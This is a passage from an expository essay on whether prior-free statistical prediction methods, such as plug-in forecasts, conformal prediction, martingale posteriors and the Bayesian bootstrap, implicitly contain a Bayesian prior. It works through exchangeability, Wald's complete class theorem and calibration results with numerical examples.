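Laplace's rule passes the test. For example, it gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 and heads, tails, heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, both equal to 1/12. We can recover the rule's prior from its predictions for a long series. In 100 flips, it gives every number of heads from 0 to 100 the same probability, 1/101, which corresponds to a uniform prior on the long-run share of heads. The half-count rule instead gives 100 heads about nine times the probability of 50 heads, because its prior is highest near 0 and 1.

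De Finetti's theorem requires a sequence that could continue forever. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one white ball, and someone draws both without replacement. Both orders are equally likely, but the two draws can never match. No average over values of θ, the probability of drawing red, produces this, because two independent draws with the same θ match at least half the time.

### A forecast that depends on the order

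The converse of the theorem is easy to prove. If we average an independent-draws model over a prior on its parameters, the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on the order of the observations. A prediction rule that gives different probabilities to the same observations in a different order therefore cannot come from any such prior. Plug-in forecasts can depend on order in this way.

Suppose σ is known to be 1, the first value is 0, and the forecaster predicts each later value with a normal curve of variance 1 centered on the average so far. If the next two values are 0 and then 3, both forecasts are centered on 0, and the squared errors are 0 and 9, for a total of 9. If they arrive as 3 and then 0, the forecasts are centered on 0 and 1.5, and the squared errors are 9 and 2.25, for a total of 11.25. The log loss of each forecast is a constant plus half the squared error, so the joint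 density is about three times as high for the first order as for the second.

Now give the curve variance 1 + 1/n after n values, as the pivot and the flat prior do. The variances are 2 and then 1.5, and dividing each squared error by its variance gives

$$\frac{0}{2} + \frac{9}{1.5} = 6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{9}{2} + \frac{2.25}{1.5} = 6 .$$

The total log loss is 5.39 in both orders. The totals match for any data because each new value raises the sum of squares about the average by its squared error divided by 1 + 1/n, and the final sum of squares does not depend on the order.

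The repaired coin rule that forecasts one half until both sides have appeared also fails, because it assigns probability 1/12 to heads, tails, heads, heads but only 1/16 to heads, heads, heads, tails.

Even these rules are Bayesian in a weaker sense, because any fixed forecasting rule defines a joint distribution for the whole series. A person could hold this distribution as a belief without accepting a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But under this distribution, the observations would not be independent draws from a fixed population, and there is no unknown parameter to have a prior over. If "hidden prior" means only this joint distribution, every forecasting rule has one, so we learn very little about a rule by pointing it out.

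### Wald's complete class theorem

Another argument that prior-free predictions contain a hidden prior is based on performance. Abraham Wald called a method admissible if no other method does at least as well for every parameter value and better for at least one. In his complete class theorem, he proved, roughly, that every admissible method is Bayesian or a limit of Bayesian methods.

For example, a coin might have either θ = 0.5 or θ = 0.9. A forecasting rule has an average loss in each case, and these two losses can be plotted as a point. The points for all possible rules form a convex region, because a forecaster can choose between two rules at random. The admissible rules lie along the region's lower left edge. At any point on that edge, a straight line touches the region without crossing it, and the slope of the line gives two weights. The rule at that point has the smallest weighted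 average of the two losses, so it is the Bayesian rule with those weights as the prior.

The argument that prior-free predictions contain a hidden prior has some force. Suppose a forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.8 after three heads in three flips. A Bayesian would give the same forecast after starting with a 34 per cent chance that the coin was biased. If the forecaster also says 0.8 after two heads in three flips, the matching initial chance is 82 per cent. No single prior gives both forecasts, so some other rule predicts at least as well for both coins and better for at least one.

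According to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu, 2016), every admissible method is Bayesian if the parameter has finitely many values and losses are finite. Without such conditions, admissible methods may be only limits of Bayesian ones, or Bayesian with an improper prior, and even these weaker results need strong assumptions.

*Admissible predictive density estimation* (2008) proves that, for the normal model with an unknown mean, every forecast that is admissible under Kullback–Leibler divergence is Bayesian, if improper priors are allowed. The plug-in forecast is not Bayesian, and the flat-prior forecast has a lower average divergence for every μ. After a hundred measurements, though, the average is 0.005000 for the plug-in forecast and 0.004975 for the flat-prior forecast. A method can therefore match no prior and still be almost as good as the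 Bayesian method that beats it.

*A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* objects that the theorem shows only that every local optimum is Bayesian. Someone who always forecasts one half is a Bayesian who is certain that the coin is fair. No other rule does better for every value of θ, but this one forecasts badly if the coin's θ is 0.9. The theorem does not determine which prior to use, whereas a frequentist criterion, such as the smallest worst-case loss, picks out a particular rule. The essay adds that many frequentist methods match no prior and often perform well anyway.

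The commenter answered that Bayesianism is a background theory of knowledge that explains why algorithms work, and was never meant to be a toolbox. This is a reasonable defence of Bayesian reasoning, but in making it the commenter gives up the claim that, by the theorem, each successful method contains a prior. The theorem also depends on how one measures loss. It does not apply directly to the requirement that an interval have 95 per cent coverage for every parameter value, because that requirement is a constraint on the method, not a goal of minimising average loss.

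### Why conformal output is not in general Bayesian

In *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, Datta and colleagues give several reasons why they think conformal prediction is not equivalent to Bayesian prediction. The first is that conformal prediction produces a set, and turning that set into a distribution requires a further assumption, such as Hill's.

Their second reason is that a conformal interval depends on the mix of inputs in the calibration set, as it did with the warm and cool rooms. Suppose the errors of a correct prediction model have a standard deviation of 1 + x, where the input x lies between 0 and 1. With the absolute error as the score, a team that calibrates on many inputs spread evenly over that range gets a 90 per cent interval that extends about 2.5 either side of the prediction. For a case with the same x, a team whose inputs are mostly small (Datta and colleagues use a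 Beta(2, 5) distribution) gets about 2.1. A Bayesian who models outcomes given inputs would learn nothing about how outcomes depend on inputs from the mix of inputs alone.

The third reason is that no ordinary joint distribution has these ranks as its conditional probabilities. Two values are enough to show why. Suppose that their order does not matter and that they never tie. The rank rule gives the second value an even chance of exceeding the first, whatever the first one was. For any number c, one can then work out the probability that X₂ > X₁ > c in two ways:

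$$\tfrac12 \Pr(X_1 > c) \;=\; \Pr(X_2 > X_1 > c) \;=\; \tfrac12 \Pr(X_1 > c \text{ and } X_2 > c).$$

The left side follows from the rank rule, and the right side follows from the symmetry between the two values. So whenever the first value exceeds c, the second must too. Since this holds for every c, the two values would have to be equal, which contradicts the assumption that they never tie.

The flat prior for a normal mean also gives the second value an even chance of exceeding the first. It avoids the contradiction only because it is not a probability distribution. No proper prior can reproduce the pivot's forecasts for every possible first value, so although the pivot agrees exactly with the flat prior, its forecasts do not follow from any beliefs a person could coherently hold before seeing data.

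Datta and colleagues also prove that the forecasting rules that are both conformal and Bayesian form a "meagre" set, which in topology means a negligible one. This result seems weaker than it sounds. The proof relies on a conformal rule using only a summary of the past data, such as ranks or errors, and on rules that use only a given summary being rare among all possible rules. A Bayesian with the normal model and the prior 1/σ also uses only a summary, the average and the sum of squares, so the same proof would make that Bayesian's rule rare too.

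Their other arguments are enough to show that conformal prediction in general has no hidden prior, and none of them disputes its coverage.

### Starting from the forecasts

Other statisticians accept part of each side's case. They want a posterior for quantities such as μ, but want to specify only forecasts. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2023) attributes uncertainty about a parameter to missing observations, since someone who had seen the entire population would know the parameter exactly. The paper therefore expresses this uncertainty by simulating the rest of the population, a method called predictive resampling.

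1. Forecast the next observation from the data so far.
2. Draw a value at random from that forecast and add it to the data as if it were real.
3. Repeat until the estimate of interest, such as the average, has settled down, and record it.
4. Return to the real data and start again, many times over.

The recorded estimates form the posterior. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that if the forecasts come from a Bayesian model, this procedure gives that model's ordinary posterior. Fong and colleagues illustrate this result with ten observations of variance 1 and a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, which give a posterior mean of 1.84. Each simulated path of 1,000 further observations settled at its own value, and the distribution of these values was very close to the exact posterior.

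The arithmetic is simple for the laboratory if σ is known to be 1. With m values so far, a new draw from a normal curve of variance 1 + 1/m moves the average by a random amount with variance 1/(m(m + 1)). Adding up all future moves from m = n onwards gives

$$\sum_{m=n}^{\infty} \frac{1}{m(m+1)} = \frac1n,$$

the variance of the flat-prior posterior for μ. For five measurements this is 0.2.

The forecasts need not come from a prior. Fong and colleagues require only that the sequence of forecasts be a martingale, which means that today's forecast equals the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts. The simplest case is to draw each new value from the data so far and add a copy of it to the data. Holmes and Walker explain that this is the Bayesian bootstrap, which Don Rubin introduced in 1981. Efron's bootstrap draws other samples of five, while Rubin's keeps the five measurements fixed and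 simulates the rest of the population. For the laboratory's average, Efron's gives a standard deviation of 0.31 and Rubin's gives 0.28.

The Bayesian bootstrap has a Bayesian interpretation as a limiting case of a prior over whole distributions, but that limiting prior is as odd as Beta(0, 0). It implies that all future measurements will repeat one of the five values already seen, and that after three heads all future flips will be heads.

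Plug-in forecasts depart further from the usual priors. Bissiri and colleagues consider the normal forecast with variance 1 around the current average, the rule that failed the order test. Each move in the average now has variance 1/(m + 1)², and after five measurements the variances of all future moves add up to 0.181 instead of 0.2. So a posterior for μ exists, although no prior over μ produces the forecasts. This posterior is slightly too narrow, so its 95 per cent interval contains the true mean 93.8 per cent of the time. Bissiri and colleagues call such posteriors "prior free". They do not regard the forecasts as conditional probabilities, because they never specify a joint distribution for the observed data.

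These forecasts are not a martingale, because after five measurements the sixth has variance 1 but the seventh has variance 1 + 1/36, or about 1.028. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (Battiston and Cappello, 2026) shows that if such discrepancies add up to a finite total, the simulated series behaves more and more like an exchangeable one. The condition also covers forecasts from kernel estimates, which place a small smooth curve around each past value, and a bootstrap that re-estimates a parametric model as it adds simulated values.

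Something like de Finetti's prior reappears here. In the limit, the simulated observations are independent draws from a random distribution, and Battiston and Cappello describe the law of that distribution as the counterpart of the prior. But this law is a consequence of the forecasting rule, and nobody chose it. For rules like the plug-in one, using it as the prior in Bayes's theorem would not reproduce the rule's forecasts for the early observations.

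### Whether these posteriors are calibrated

A posterior that exists is not necessarily a reliable one. Frazier and Wang (2026), in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, find that the forecasting rule completely determines the stated uncertainty. For a mean, the large-sample coverage of a 95 per cent interval is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the forecasts}}{\text{true variance}}}\right) - 1 .$$

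If the forecasts have half the true variance, this gives 83 per cent coverage. Coverage was lower in simulations with a normal forecasting rule whose variance started at half the sample variance. It ranged from 70.5 to 74.5 per cent for samples of 100 to 500, probably because the narrow draws also reduce the variance estimate that later draws use. A rule that doubled the variance had 100 per cent coverage, and the unaltered rule had 92 to 95 per cent. Results were similar when the same kind of forecasts were used on data from a skewed gamma distribution, since only the mean and variance matter here.

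The shape of the forecast also matters for other quantities. Fong and Yiu proposed a version for quantiles in 2025. Frazier and Wang argue that its intervals are unlikely to be calibrated for quantiles in general, and show that coverage can be arbitrarily close to zero in the worst cases. They propose comparing simulated data with the observed data before using the intervals.

Stopping the simulation early also causes undercoverage. With n observations and M simulated values, the average has only M/(n + M) of its eventual variance. For 500 observations and 1,000 simulated values that share is two thirds, which implies that a nominal 95 per cent interval has 89 per cent coverage. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) tested such a method on directions, such as compass bearings, using 5,000 simulated data sets for each design. With 500 observations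 and 1,000 simulated values, the nominal 95 per cent intervals had 88 to 89 per cent coverage. A corrected version needed only 100 simulated values, but with ten observations its interval for the direction was too wide, with 99.2 per cent coverage and an average length of 1.12, compared with 92.1 per cent and 0.68 for an ordinary Bayesian analysis.

*Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (Wang, Fong and Frazier, 2026) offers a remedy that brings back the ordinary bootstrap, starting each simulated path from a bootstrap resample of the data instead of the data themselves. For a mean, resampling adds roughly the right variance on its own and the simulated path adds more, so the total is large enough even if the forecasts are too narrow. If the forecasts have half the true variance, the 95 per cent interval covers about 98 per cent of the time, and if they have the right variance it covers about 99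 per cent. The intervals are therefore safe but wider than necessary. The method needs no more simulation than before. It is also a frequentist repair, because resampling shows how the answer would change with a different sample.

### Two readings of "without a prior"

Frequentists say that the t interval uses no prior because its justification doesn't need one. The 95 per cent coverage holds for each pair of values of μ and σ separately, so nobody has to state a distribution for them. The prior 1/σ gives the same numbers, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee or add an assumption to it. In the comments on Andrew Gelman's blog post *An economist wrote in, asking why it would make sense to fit*, a reader named Ram argues that working backwards to a prior often misses the point of a method. He writes that the bootstrap's implied prior looks odd, but that frequentists use the bootstrap because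 its coverage is right in large samples under fairly weak assumptions.

When Bayesians say that a prior-free prediction contains a hidden prior, they usually mean that people who act on the prediction behave as if they had one. The t curve gives a reading above 12 a probability of 4.4 per cent. A laboratory that uses this figure to decide whether to buy an instrument with a longer scale makes the same decision as a Bayesian with the prior 1/σ. If its staff know that the true value is close to 10, their decision ignores that knowledge. A frequentist can reply that 4.4 per cent is the failure rate of a bound, not the chance of this particular event, but the laboratory still needs that chance in order to decide.

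Gelman thinks the labels matter less than either side supposes. In the post he imagines a Ms. Bayesian whose evil twin copies everything she does but describes it in non-Bayesian terms. The twin gets the same results, though she may find them harder to justify because she cannot appeal to a model of how the data arose. He adds in the comments that translation works in both directions. Working out the frequency properties of a Bayesian method shows when to trust it, and finding the model that a classical procedure corresponds to can reveal what is wrong with the procedure. For example, the plug-in forecast for the coin implies a prior of near certainty that the coin always lands the same way up.
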